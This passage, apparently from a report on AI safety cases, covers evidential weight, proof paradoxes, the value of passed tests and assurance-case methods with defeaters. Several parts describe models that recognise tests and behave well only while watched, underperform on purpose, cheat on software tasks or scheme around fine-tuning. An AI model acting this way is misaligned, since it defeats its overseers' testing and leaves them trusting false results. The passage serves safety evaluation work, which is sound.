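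At the rodeo, the gross weight of evidence about A is close to zero. Cohen's solution is to treat a trial as a contest between two cases, each strong or weak in its own right, rather than as a fixed total of probability that the parties divide between them. The organisers' case can then be too weak to win even if A's is no better. *The Weights of Evidence* (Nance, 2008) applies Keynes's idea to a separate decision about whether the evidence is ready for anyone to decide on. Nance would generally leave this decision to the judge, as part of the burden of production. In Blue Bus, a judge might ask why nobody had looked at the depot's records.

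The rodeo case itself is awkward for Nance's approach because there is no more evidence to find. Sending the organisers away for more would be pointless, but charging A still seems unjust.

Smith thinks the fault is in the kind of evidence rather than the amount. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. If the eyewitness is wrong about the blue bus, something must explain the error, such as a lie, a hallucination or another company's bus with a Blue-Bus logo. If the only evidence is that 90% of the buses are Blue-Bus's, and the bus was one of the other 10%, there is nothing to explain. Smith proposes that courts require normic support, and suggests that they could keep a probability threshold as well. The threshold would still help when a witness is open to so many kinds of error that one of them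 is quite likely, even though any of them would need explaining.

DNA evidence is a problem for this proposal. Police sometimes identify a suspect only by running DNA from a crime scene through a database. An innocent person could match by chance, which needs no special explanation, so Smith's standard would rule out a conviction based on the match alone, however unlikely a chance match is. Smith acknowledges that courts have convicted people on little more than a match. Di Bello argues in *Proof Paradoxes and Normic Support* that if such matches fail the standard, virtually all other trial evidence fails it too. Blome-Tillmann gives a counterexample in *Statistical Evidence, Normalcy, and the Gatecrasher Paradox* and concludes that normic support can't explain why bare statistics seem inadequate.

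Pardo and Allen (2018), in *Relative Plausibility and its Critics*, reject the probabilistic account of proof altogether. In their theory, a court compares the two sides' explanations by how coherent and simple they are and how much of the evidence they cover. In a civil case the more plausible explanation wins. "A paid" and "A climbed the fence" account equally well for A's presence in the seats, so the organisers' explanation is no more plausible than A's. But Nance (2016), in the book chapter *Keynesian Weight and Decision Making*, points out that a court can compare two explanations on hardly any evidence, so the worry about weight applies to plausibility as much as to probability. Nance (2019), in *The limitations of relative plausibility theory*, adds that the theory is incomplete even as a description of how people reason about evidence.

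Some writers would accept the bare probability. Krauss (2022), in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, defends this position for both criminal and civil cases. Ross, in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*, defends it for some civil cases. Ross draws on lawsuits over medicines and industrial negligence in which a member of a known group caused the harm, but no evidence could show which one. If the court refuses to use statistics, the injured person gets nothing, which can also be a serious injustice. Error rates also support this view. A court that always held the Blue-Bus company liable for such accidents would be wrong 10% of the time, and one that never did would be wrong 90% of the time.

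The rule would create bad incentives. The Blue-Bus company would pay for every unwitnessed accident, so its competitors would have less reason to drive carefully. Similarly, an AI developer who could rely on the statistics for a family of models would have less reason to test the next model.

Enoch, Fisher and Spectre make another proposal, which is easier to use outside a courtroom. They ask whether the evidence would have been different if the claim had been false. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the Blue-Bus company would still own 90% of the buses, but an honest witness would have testified differently. Smith objects that a court can't tell whether this condition holds, because it can't tell from the testimony whether the witness would have lied. A developer is better placed than a court because it can plant a dangerous tendency in a copy of the model and see whether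 the test result changes.

### Measuring how far evidence moves a claim

Safety engineers have ways to put numbers on weight. In Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, the starting point is that P(C|E), the probability of a claim C given evidence E, may be high only because people already believed C. To find out what the evidence added, an assessor has to compare this probability with P(C), the probability before the evidence arrived. Barrett and colleagues give two measures for use in AI safety cases:

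Ratio: log(P(C|E) / P(C))

Difference: P(C|E) − P(C)

Both measures are zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. Suppose a reviewer moves from 50% to 90% after reading some test results. The ratio measure, in base-ten logarithms, is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm", and the difference is 0.40. A reviewer who moves from 95% to 96% ends with a higher probability, but the measures are only 0.005 and 0.01. Almost all of that 96% comes from the reviewer's prior belief, and the safety case may never mention the reasons for that belief.

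These measures have a weakness that matters for safety, which is that they leave little room for evidence when the claim was already likely. If the prior probability is 90%, even perfect evidence can't score more than 0.046 on the ratio measure or 0.10 on the difference. Good's measure avoids this by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false:

Good: log(P(E|C) / P(E|not C))

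If safe models pass a test 99% of the time and dangerous ones pass it 0.1% of the time, a pass scores 3.0 on Good's measure, whatever anyone believed before. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the earlier manifesto for the same method, also says that evidence has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest asking experts for several of these judgments, partly because using Good's measure makes them consider the contrary view.

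Evidence for only one part of a compound claim can give the whole claim a good score. Bloomfield and Rushby use the example of a card drawn from a pack. Learning that it is an ace raises the chance that it is the ace of hearts from one in 52 to one in four, a large increase whether measured as a ratio or a difference. The ace of hearts is red, but learning that the card is an ace leaves the chance that it is red at 50%. In the same way, poor results on hacking exercises can raise the probability that a model "is weak at hacking and has no dangerous goals", though they may be no evidence about its goals. The developer should score the two parts separately.

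### What a passed test is worth

Safety cases often rely on null results, in which a test for danger finds none. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on how often a dangerous model would pass the test.

Suppose the prior chance that a model is dangerous is 10%, and that a safe model passes the test 95% of the time. Of 1,000 such models, 900 would be safe and 855 of those would pass. If dangerous models pass 30% of the time, 30 of the 100 dangerous ones would pass as well. The chance that a model which passed is dangerous is then:

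30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%

Now suppose that dangerous models recognise the test and behave well while it lasts, so that they pass 90% of the time. Ninety of them would pass, and the chance becomes:

90 / (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%

The result in the test records is the same in both cases, but the second pass has barely changed the original 10%.

| | Dangerous models pass 30% of the time | Dangerous models pass 90% of the time |
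|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger after a pass | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| Chance of danger after a fail | 61% | 18% |
| Ratio measure of a pass, for "the model is safe" | 0.031 | 0.002 |
| Difference measure of a pass | 0.066 | 0.005 |
| Good's measure of a pass | 0.50 | 0.02 |

In both columns, the probability of safety after a pass is above 90%. A board that saw only that probability might think both tests had gone well.

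There is current evidence that models can recognise tests, and METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 arose from this possibility. METR did not estimate how often a dangerous model would pass, so the 90% above is only an illustration.

A pass can still be evidence of safety when the model detects that it is being tested, because a safe model may detect this too and would behave well anyway. A pass is weaker evidence if a dangerous model would detect the test and change its behaviour. Testing copies of the model with planted faults can show how often this happens, but the estimate will be too low if the copies are worse than a truly dangerous model at detecting tests.

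Repeating the test is a poor remedy. If dangerous models never recognise the test and each attempt is independent, five passes reduce the chance of danger from 10% to about 0.03%. But suppose there is a 50% chance that a dangerous model can recognise the test, and that a model which can will pass 90% of the time. Five passes then leave the chance of danger at about 4%, more than a hundred times higher. Further passes would reduce it only slowly, because nearly all the remaining danger comes from models that the test rarely catches.

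### Evidence of a different kind

Bloomfield and Rushby derive a general rule for what a second piece of evidence adds. If E₁ is the evidence already in hand and E₂ is the new evidence, then:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the proportion by which the new evidence raises the probability of the claim. The right side is largest when the new evidence would be surprising given only what people already know, but not if the claim is true. After a run of successful tests, another success is unsurprising, so Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that an engineer who has tested some software look next for a different kind of evidence, such as an analysis of the code without running it.

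The model that passed the better test has a 3.4% chance of being dangerous. Suppose the developer then gives it a slightly altered version of that test. A dangerous model that passed once will probably pass again for the same reason, say 90% of the time, so a second pass lowers the chance of danger only to 3.2%. If the developer instead gives it a test that uses a different method, which such a model would pass only 30% of the time, a pass lowers the chance to 1.1%. Both results assume that safe models pass 95% of the time.

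For an AI model, a different method might be to examine the network's internal activity, or to search the training records for anything that would have rewarded bad behaviour. The weeks of public use that reassured METR about Opus 4.6 also provided a different kind of evidence, because real use can expose behaviour that artificial scenarios missed. Such evidence adds less if the harm is rare or would have gone unnoticed.

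### "Earlier models were safe"

Anthropic's appeal to Claude Opus 4's predecessors was about the model's abilities. A developer could argue for safety in the same way, by saying that the next model is probably safe because every earlier model in the family was.

Taken alone, this statistic is like the evidence against A at the rodeo, though it gives its conclusion a higher probability. It places the new model in a group but includes no information about the model itself. The group's record might be exactly the same if the new model were the first dangerous one.

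The developer can reasonably reply that the models in a family have causes in common. The same company trained them, often with much of the same data and methods, so whatever made the earlier models safe may make the next one safe. The spectators at the rodeo have no comparable link, since whether one person pays has no effect on whether the next person does. Smith mentions that Judith Jarvis Thomson tried to use a causal condition of this sort to separate testimony from statistics. A blue bus can cause a witness to report a blue bus, but the accident did not help cause the company's market share.

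A good record is much stronger evidence when there is also a causal reason to expect safety, as in aviation. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system runs for *n* hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. To establish the failure rate that airliners need, about one critical failure in a billion hours, engineers would have to test for around 115,000 years. They can test for much less time because they understand the design. If they are already 95% confident that it has no critical faults, *n* hours without a failure make it likely that another 10*n* will follow. Regulators can then accept a new type of aircraft if the evidence meets the requirements for its first few months, and rely on growing experience after that.

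But that calculation uses a system's record to predict the behavior of that same system. A new AI model differs from the last one, often in the ways that made its developer want to build it. Suppose that, of the 10% prior chance of danger, four percentage points come from features the new model shares with earlier models and six from features that changed. Even if the record ruled out danger from the shared features, the chance would fall only to 6 in 96, or about 6%. For example, OpenAI could not have learned from its earlier models' record that calculator hacking would appear with GPT-5.1.

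Smith's account leads to a similar conclusion. If a dangerous model came out of a safe family, there would have to be an explanation, so the record provides some normic support. But the developer has listed everything it changed, and each change is a possible explanation. This is close to the case of the witness with many possible sources of error, where the claim has normic support but may still not be very probable.

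The record may also be misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby give an example from the Second World War, when the US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its planes. The planes that came back had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and only 1.11 in the engine, which seemed to favour armouring the fuselage. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that planes hit badly in the engine had not returned to be counted. Similarly, a developer that withholds any model that looks dangerous will have a clean record for its released models, however risky its training methods are. And if it tested the whole family in the same way, the models may be recorded as safe only because the same test missed the same fault each time.

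An argument from earlier models is worth including if the developer lists what has stayed the same, what has changed, and what evidence it has about the changes. Without the list, a reader can't tell how much of the earlier models' record applies to the new model.

### What a mark for weight would add

Suppose two safety cases both put the chance that a model is dangerous at about 3.4%. In the first, the developer started at 10%, and the model then passed a test that dangerous models usually fail. In the second, the developer started at 3.5%, based on the record of earlier models in the same family, and the model then passed a test that dangerous models nearly always pass. The two cases would get the same mark for probability, but the first would get a higher mark for weight because only its developer learned much from examining the new model.

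The difference matters when a reader disagrees with the developer's starting point. Suppose a board member puts the prior chance of danger at 20% and the developer puts it at 10%. If the model passes the test that dangerous models pass 30% of the time, their estimates fall to 7.3% and 3.4%, which closes more than half of the gap between them. If it passes the test that dangerous models pass 90% of the time, their estimates fall only to 19% and 9.5%, almost as far apart as before.

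A useful mark would therefore give the probability before and after the evidence, and the chance that the result would have been the same if the claim were false. The developer should also explain how it got that last figure, because a guess of 30% is worth much less than a rate measured on copies with planted faults. This information covers the net weight. To cover the gross weight, the developer also needs to note what evidence it could still collect, which a good statement of analytic confidence already includes.

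Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) want the weight of evidence for a claim to pass a threshold before an argument can use the claim as a premise. Following Nance's separation of roles, a reviewer could decide whether the evidence meets that threshold, and return the case if an obvious and practical test is missing. The board would then decide whether the model is safe enough. If no further evidence is available, as in the rodeo example, returning the case achieves nothing, and the board has to decide with the evidence it has or restrict the model until it can learn more.

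The mark should not be a count of tests. A developer could report 500 passes, which looks like a lot of evidence, but a dangerous model that recognised the first test as a test would have recognised the other 499 too.

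## Confidence arguments and defeaters in assurance cases

A reader can know how far a test moved a probability without knowing what might be wrong with the test. Safety engineers can record such doubts alongside the arguments they could weaken in *assurance cases*, a family of documents that includes safety cases and also covers properties such as security and reliability. Some engineers write a second argument about how far to trust the first. Others attach specific objections, called defeaters, to parts of the argument and record what became of each.

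### A second argument about the first

In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues complained that safety cases mixed explanations of how the design reduced a risk with explanations of why readers should trust the evidence. Writers seemed to include anything that might bear on safety, so the arguments rambled and their weak points were easy to miss.

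Hawkins and colleagues proposed writing two linked arguments. The *safety argument* contains only claims about the system and how it deals with each hazard. The *confidence argument* gives the reasons for believing the safety argument. Their example is an imaginary insulin pump, which its makers call adequately safe because they have dealt with five hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. The reasons for thinking these are the only hazards belong in the confidence argument.

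A confidence argument attaches to the safety argument wherever the author asserts one of three things:

| What the author asserts | Example | What the confidence argument has to show |
|---|---|---|
| These smaller claims are enough for the larger one | If the makers have dealt with every hazard, the pump is safe | Arguing hazard by hazard suits this device |
| This background information is right | The list of hazards is complete and correct | The list fits the pump and its users, and its compilers did careful work |
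| This evidence supports this claim | Stress tests show that a part can bear the expected forces | The tests were of the right kind, and the testers followed the procedure |

A reader's confidence in a claim comes from the inferences, background information and evidence it rests on, so claims don't get confidence arguments of their own. For the same reason, a label such as "inferred" belongs mainly on the step that leads to a claim.

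For each assertion, the author gives reasons to believe it, lists the remaining gaps in knowledge, and explains why those gaps are tolerable. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps *assurance deficits*. A gap can be tolerable because evidence against the assertion probably doesn't exist, or because the rest of the argument would survive if the assertion were wrong. For example, the word processor that the pump's designers used might have corrupted the design document, but nobody has reported such a fault, and tests on the finished pump would probably expose an error in the document. If a gap is not tolerable, the makers can change the design, restrict how people use the pump, add an independent line of evidence or do more testing.

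An assurance deficit is close to what an AI developer would label "unknown". If nobody has checked a program for infinite loops, Hawkins and colleagues say the author should ask how likely a check would be to find one. Similarly, a developer who has not tested a model with better tools should estimate what such a test would find instead of just noting that nobody has run it.

They also advise looking for gaps that several lines of argument share. For example, suppose every test of a model relied on reading its chain of thought. Someone writing a confidence argument for each test might call this gap tolerable because the other tests would make up for it, but the other tests all have the same gap.

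One difficulty with the method is that a confidence argument also contains assertions, and someone could ask for an argument about those. Hawkins and colleagues would stop when no reasonable observer would deny that the evidence offers some support. That rule may work for a word processor with a long record. An AI developer would have trouble deciding where to stop, because reasonable observers disagree about whether an alignment benchmark measures alignment at all. The 2011 paper also doesn't establish that confidence arguments make safety judgments more accurate. Hawkins and colleagues report clearer and shorter safety arguments from preliminary experience, without measurements.

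### What the notations already mark

Engineers often draw these arguments as diagrams, with symbols for some kinds of missing support. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle is a claim, called a goal, and a circle is a reference to evidence. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), which sets the rules for the notation, defines an assumption, drawn as an oval with the letter A, as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not developed the argument for it. A small solid square means that there is a separate confidence argument, as Hawkins and colleagues proposed.

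Assumptions and undeveloped goals both lack support. An author who draws an assumption wants the reader to accept it, while one who draws the diamond for an undeveloped goal admits that work remains. Neither symbol shows how doubtful the statement is. For example, "The hospital has electricity" and "the testers drew out everything the model can do" would both appear as ovals with an A.

The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry standards body, has a more detailed scheme for software that stores and exchanges assurance cases. In OMG's *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, usually shortened to SACM, every claim has one of six states:

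| SACM state | What it means | Nearest label for an AI claim |
|---|---|---|
| Asserted | The author puts the claim forward and should support it; this is the default | Directly evidenced or inferred |
| Needs support | The author has yet to provide further argument or evidence | Often unknown, but the evidence may exist |
| Assumed | The author declares the claim true without supporting it | An assumption behind an inferred claim, or unknown if there is no reason to believe it |
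| Axiomatic | The author declares the claim true by its nature | None needed |
| Defeated | Counter-evidence or a counter-argument defeats the claim | None; the evidence counts against it |
| As cited | The claim takes its state from a claim elsewhere | Whatever label the original has |

The states mostly record what the author has done about a claim, such as supporting it or choosing not to. They don't record how far the claim goes beyond the observations, which is the most important distinction for an AI safety case. For example, "the model failed all 300 attempts" and "the model cannot attack a power grid" would both be "asserted", although the second goes far beyond the first.

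SACM is better at handling claims cited from elsewhere. If a risk report cites a conclusion about an earlier model and someone later defeats that conclusion, the "as cited" claim in the new report becomes defeated too. This would help against the layering that the Senate committee found in the Iraq estimate. However, only the claim's state carries over, so a reader would still have to look up the original caveats.

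The six states also apply to the links between claims, so an author can mark the step from exercises to hacking ability as "assumed" and leave the test result as "asserted". SACM also lets an author attach a claim *about* a claim, such as how confident to be in it. Users can add their own attributes too, so a developer could add "directly evidenced", "inferred" and "unknown" without waiting for a new version. OMG kept the same states in version 2.3, the formal version since October 2023, and published a beta of version 2.4 in September 2026.

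### A positive case, a search for doubts and a judgment

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's Assurance 2.0 method aims for *indefeasible* confidence, meaning that no credible new information would change the decision. An author works towards it in three stages.

The author starts with a positive case, in which the smaller claims, together with side-claims that state any missing conditions, should guarantee the larger one. Barrett and colleagues show this with an invented extension of the cyber template. The developer claims it can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Supporting claims give the time needed to detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the model down. These times add up to seven days only if each activity begins as soon as the last one ends, so the case includes the side-claim that "there is no delay between them", which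 a reviewer who has worked in a large company will know to question.

At the bottom of the argument tree, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) separates what the evidence is from what it means. A *measured claim* might be that tests covered the code to a stated standard and found no faults. The *useful claim* above it might be that the program has no unreachable code. This distinction is nearly the same as the one between directly evidenced and inferred claims, and whoever writes the case has to justify the step from the measured claim to the useful one.

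The author and reviewers then search for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to record them. Anyone can attach a worry to any part of the tree as a defeater, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Until someone has dealt with it, that part of the tree and every claim that depends on it, up to the top, count as *unsupported*. If an investigation *sustains* the defeater, the developer has to change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it *refutes* the defeater, the original argument stands, and the author can keep the exchange as a comment for later readers.

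Their example is an electrician's argument that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all in order. The defeater is that three sound parts today don't guarantee a working light next month. Nobody had noticed that the top claim left out how long the light should keep working. The electrician has to specify a period in that claim and add evidence about how long the parts will last. AI developers can similarly call a model safe without specifying for how long or with which tools.

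A claim can be unsupported without being false. If the developer's shutdown test turned out to be worthless, the developer might still manage to shut the model down in time. Concluding otherwise would be the fallacy of denying the antecedent. A failed argument that a model is safe therefore does not show that the model is dangerous.

Finally, the author judges the *residual doubts*, which someone has examined but could not remove. Bloomfield and Rushby allow an author to accept a doubt only if its risk is negligible, and they want someone to consider how many such doubts there are. These doubts can concern reasoning that makes a conclusion likely but not certain, a minor weakness in many pieces of evidence, or a step that is logically valid but wrong for the setting. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding doubts about the outside world, such as changes the developer can't control.

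The last stage, accepting a defeater as a residual risk, is the easiest to abuse. The software that supports Assurance 2.0 treats an accepted defeater as false. If it was the only open doubt, the top claim changes from "unsupported" to "true" although nobody has learned anything new. The author has to justify the decision, but a board member who reads only the top claim won't see the justification. Each accepted doubt should therefore appear beside the top claim, with the name of whoever accepted it and their reason.

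Few engineers seem to use the full method. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. At most two of them mentioned Assurance 2.0.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim itself is false. An *undermining* defeater attacks the quality of the evidence. An *undercutting* defeater attacks the inference, so the evidence may be good and still not support the claim.

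In an invented example, the developer claims that it would take the model offline within a day if the safety case failed. The evidence is that staff tested the emergency protocol and it worked. The side-claim is that the test resembled real conditions. The defeater is evidence that the developer would not follow the protocol when a shutdown would cost it money.

Barrett and colleagues describe this defeater as potentially *rebutting* the side-claim, because it is evidence that the test was unlike a real emergency. For the main claim, it is *undercutting*. The test did succeed, and the company might still act in time, but the test is no longer much reason to expect that it will. Assurance cases therefore need to record a defeater's target as well as its type.

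Other discoveries would cast doubt on the main claim in different ways. Logs showing that staff had shut down only half of the servers would undermine the evidence. If the company had once taken four days to shut down a model in a real emergency, that would be rebutting evidence.

The type of defeater matters because different types need different remedies. Repeating the test properly could fix the problem with the servers but not the undercutting defeater, since staff could pass every rehearsal and still hesitate when a shutdown would cost millions. The developer might instead give the decision to someone who isn't responsible for revenue, or hold an unannounced drill that actually interrupts the service.

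METR's objections to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 can be sorted in the same way. The follow-up questions that may have pressured staff to change their survey answers undermine the survey evidence. The possibility that the model recognised its tests undercuts the inference from good behaviour in the tests to good behaviour elsewhere. The high rate of cheating on software tasks might rebut the claim that the model has no dangerous goals, depending on what counts as a sign of such goals. METR graded its objections by severity, which helps a board judge how much to worry, but sorting them by type would help the developer decide what to do next.

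SCSC warns that people often challenge valid evidence when they should challenge how the author uses it. A reader may then conclude that test results are false and discard them, even though they would support a narrower claim.

### Arguing by elimination

Some engineers instead use *eliminative argumentation*, in which they list the ways the system could be unsafe and try to refute each one. To show that a light works, an engineer would suppose that it is faulty, list the bulb, the switch and the wiring as the possible causes, and rule them out one at a time. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory by refuting every reason to think it false. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein adapted it for assurance cases. Bloomfield and colleagues prefer positive arguments but cite reports of successful use on real systems, including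 the one that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage.

On this approach, confidence grows as defeaters are resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a simple score for this confidence, proposed by Goodenough and colleagues. If the author has listed 20 defeaters and resolved 18 of them, the score is 18|20. The bar does not mean division, but readers will probably divide anyway. A team that listed only three defeaters and resolved them all would then seem to have done better than one that resolved 27 out of 30, although the second team searched much more thoroughly. The score also gives every defeater equal weight, so a spelling mistake in a test plan counts as much as a sign that the model was deceiving its testers.

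Barrett and colleagues leave open whether removing a defeater should raise confidence in a claim or only restore it to its earlier level. The answer may depend on whether the reader had already taken the defeater into account. Suppose a reader thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being false, and four of those ten percentage points come from the worry that staff would ignore the protocol. If the developer rules that out, the reader's confidence should rise from 90% to about 94% (90 out of the remaining 96). A reader who had never thought of the worry might have started at 94%, dropped to 90% on hearing of it, and returned to 94% when the developer ruled it out. Only the first reader ends up more confident than they started.

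An argument by elimination works only if its list of defeaters is complete. Ruling out faults in the bulb, the switch and the wiring does not prove that a light will turn on, because the power company may have cut off the supply. An author who argues by elimination therefore needs a separate argument that the list is complete, as the makers of the insulin pump do.

### Doubts that nobody writes down

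People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Barrett and colleagues apply a distinction from psychology between reasoning to find out whether something is true and reasoning to reach a particular answer. Developers who want to show that their model is safe may do the second without being dishonest. For example, they might choose hacking exercises so hard that the model would fail them even if it could help with easier attacks.

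Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Charles Haddon-Cave's review of the Nimrod disaster had already highlighted many of the problems with how engineers were using safety cases. In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Richard Hawkins (2025) still lists confirmation bias, assurance after the fact and safety cases written as paperwork among the weaknesses of current practice. Hawkins, who helped to devise one of the existing notations for safety cases, argues that a better process, in which engineers look for ways the system may not be safe, would help more than new notations or tools.

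Assurance 2.0 calls for authors to look for defeaters, but it records the search poorly. Its software treats every step as sound unless someone attaches a defeater. Bloomfield and colleagues chose this over a box to tick for each approved step because a defeater records why someone objected. As a result, a step nobody has examined looks the same as one that survived a month of hostile review, and the record doesn't show doubts that the team missed or kept quiet about.

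Confidence arguments do a little better here, because the author must argue that someone has identified the gaps and cannot leave this blank. An AI developer could do the same by keeping a short record, for each important step, of who looked for problems, how long they looked, what access they had, and what they found. Readers can judge a claim such as "No defeaters found by two outside reviewers in three weeks."

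Publishing the doubts that the developer has refuted would also help. An evaluator with the same doubt would want to know that someone had already investigated it, and how. An evaluator who found only trivial doubts on the list might suspect that the search had been shallow. Safety engineers disagree about publishing refuted doubts. Bloomfield and colleagues quote a colleague's view that an assurance argument is "a brief, not a debate", and their software can hide old defeaters from evaluators.

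### Outside challengers and AI-assisted searches

The usual response to concerns about confirmation bias is to bring in people who want to find faults. Barrett and colleagues propose that the team attack its own argument first, followed by colleagues who did not help write it, and then outsiders such as evaluation groups or independent researchers. The author would revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare this process to a trial, in which the biases of the prosecution and the defence largely correct each other.

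They give one example of a successful outside review, in which reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch a missile by accident. Someone involved in the review said this was partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. METR's reviews, which led Anthropic to correct one of its own factual claims, are a better documented example.

These examples show that outsiders can find serious faults, but not how many they miss. A developer could measure that by planting known flaws in a copy of a safety case, such as a hidden change in the meaning of a key term, and counting how many the reviewers find. The opposing biases may also fail to cancel if one side has much more information. For example, an outsider who has never seen the training records will struggle to think of specific reasons to doubt them.

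Teams can also rely less on inspiration in their own searches. In a "pre-mortem", they imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Barrett and colleagues also offer a checklist of questions, such as whether "uplift" means something stricter at the top of the argument than at the bottom, or whether the designers of a test assumed that the model lacked the ability they were testing. In one entry, they encourage authors to include a threat missing from the literature.

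Barrett and colleagues recommend using language models to look for defeaters but report no trial of it. They did use a model to judge defeaters that people had already found. They asked 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyber template was to hold. The average estimates were between 62% and 73% for seven of them, and 19% for the eighth, that a model might scheme to get around fine-tuning. The estimates hardly separate the first seven, and the figure for scheming may be low because all 50 copies underestimate it in the same way.

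Bloomfield and Rushby describe a narrower use, in which a language model translates the claims into a structured form and a separate logic program checks them for contradictions. Such a check might have caught the inconsistent ratings that Mowshowitz noticed in Anthropic's August 2026 report, but it could not find a hazard nobody had mentioned. If the developer uses the model under assessment to search for doubts about that model, a dangerous model would have a reason to overlook the important ones.

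### Missing theories and incomplete lists

Assurance 2.0 lets engineers cite a *theory* when they move from a measured claim to a useful one. A theory is a self-contained account of why a particular method supports a particular kind of claim, written once and used in many cases. For example, a theory could cover analysing program code without running it. Bloomfield and Rushby think that standards bodies should publish theories rather than guidelines, ideally ones that a certifier has already approved.

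AI developers have no settled theories to cite for the most important steps in their safety cases. Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical case includes a measured claim that no new type of cyberattack has ever caused more than $1 billion of damage within seven days of its detection. The useful claim is that no new AI-enabled attack will do so either. The diagram has a place for the theory needed to connect the two claims, but no settled theory shows that AI-enabled attacks resemble earlier ones in speed and scale. People who worry about AI-enabled attacks doubt this resemblance.

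Without such theories, almost every test faces the same undercutting defeater, that the model might behave differently outside the test. Under Assurance 2.0, the claims that rest on those tests, and therefore the top claim, would stay unsupported. A developer could resolve this on paper by accepting the doubt as residual, but the doubt is far from negligible. The honest options are to narrow the claim, to gather evidence on whether behavior in tests predicts behavior outside them (for instance by using copies of the model with planted faults), or to write a risk report that leaves the doubt open.

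AI developers also lack a reliable list of failures to work through. The makers of an insulin pump know what happens to patients who get too much or too little insulin. In the cyber template, an author can rule out conventional attacks one by one, but not novel ones, because that category includes attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Barrett and colleagues run into this problem when they try to apply the final stage of Assurance 2.0. If a residual doubt remains about whether monitoring will detect a new attack in time, someone has to assess how likely such an attack is and how much harm it would do. Nobody can estimate either with confidence for an attack nobody has imagined. They suggest arguing instead that society could withstand and recover from whatever happens. That may be the best argument available, but much of the evidence for it would concern hospitals, banks and power companies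 that the developer doesn't control. To satisfy the "unknown unknowns" entry on their checklist, an author only has to acknowledge that some risks are unpredictable, which doesn't remove any doubt.

Developers can still list known failures, such as models recognizing tests, models underperforming on purpose and poor elicitation, and check each important claim against them. The list would be more useful if companies shared it and added to it after every incident. Starting early would also help, since Feakins and colleagues complain that the arguments in AI safety cases are mostly made at the point of release. A developer can respond to a doubt raised during training by changing the training, but a week before release it can only delay, restrict the model or accept the doubt.

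## How doubt about parts adds up in the whole

Small doubts add up, so a reviewer can agree that every doubt in a safety case is small and still have good reason to reject the case. The 2002 estimate on Iraq based judgments on earlier judgments without carrying forward the doubts about them. An author who does carry doubts forward needs a rule for combining them, and the right rule depends on how the parts of the case support the whole.

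### Two rules for parts that must all hold

Suppose a claim follows if every smaller claim and side-claim beneath it is true. If these parts are independent, so that learning about one would not change the probability of another, the chance that all of them are true is the product of their probabilities:

P(all true) = P(A₁) × P(A₂) × … × P(Aₙ)

The *sum-of-doubts* rule adds up the chance that each part is false, written *d*:

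P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

When three independent parts are each 90% likely to be true, multiplying gives a 72.9% chance that all three are true. Adding the three 10% doubts gives 30%, which leaves a chance of at least 70%. Adding the doubts works even if the parts aren't independent, because the chance that at least one part is false can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. The result is exact when no two parts can be false together, and otherwise underestimates the chance that all the parts are true.

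Barrett and colleagues applied both rules to an invented safety case, which claimed that a model would be taken offline within seven days of a new kind of attack. They made up confidences of 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for shutting the model down. The product rule gave about 20% confidence in the whole claim. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the other rule could not guarantee any confidence above zero.

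This small piece of argument has seven components: three judgments from evidence, a side-claim for each, and the side-claim that there is no delay between the activities. They found that 95% confidence in the whole requires about 99.3% confidence in each component, whichever rule the assessor uses.

A full safety case is much larger. Fifty independent components at 99.3% give about 70% overall, and the sum-of-doubts rule guarantees at least 65%. To get back to 95%, each of the fifty would need about 99.9%. Few claims about how a company will behave in an emergency, or what a model would do outside its tests, could warrant such a figure.

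The 70% is the chance that the whole argument holds. A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails, so 70% is a lower limit on the chance of safety rather than an estimate of it.

Barrett and colleagues also point out that these rules penalise thoroughness. A developer who replaces one vague step at 95% with five careful steps at 98% ends up with about 90%. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the result by hand to compensate, which Barrett and colleagues consider ad hoc. The lower figure may also be more accurate, if whoever gave the vague step 95% overlooked doubts that splitting it revealed.

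### The same grades can support very different wholes

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either rule for general use. The results are always low near the top of a large argument, and they hardly depend on how the argument works. Bloomfield and Rushby now choose a calculation according to how the parts relate to one another. Their example has three claims, at 90%, 85% and 80%:

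| How the three claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the whole |
|---|---|---|
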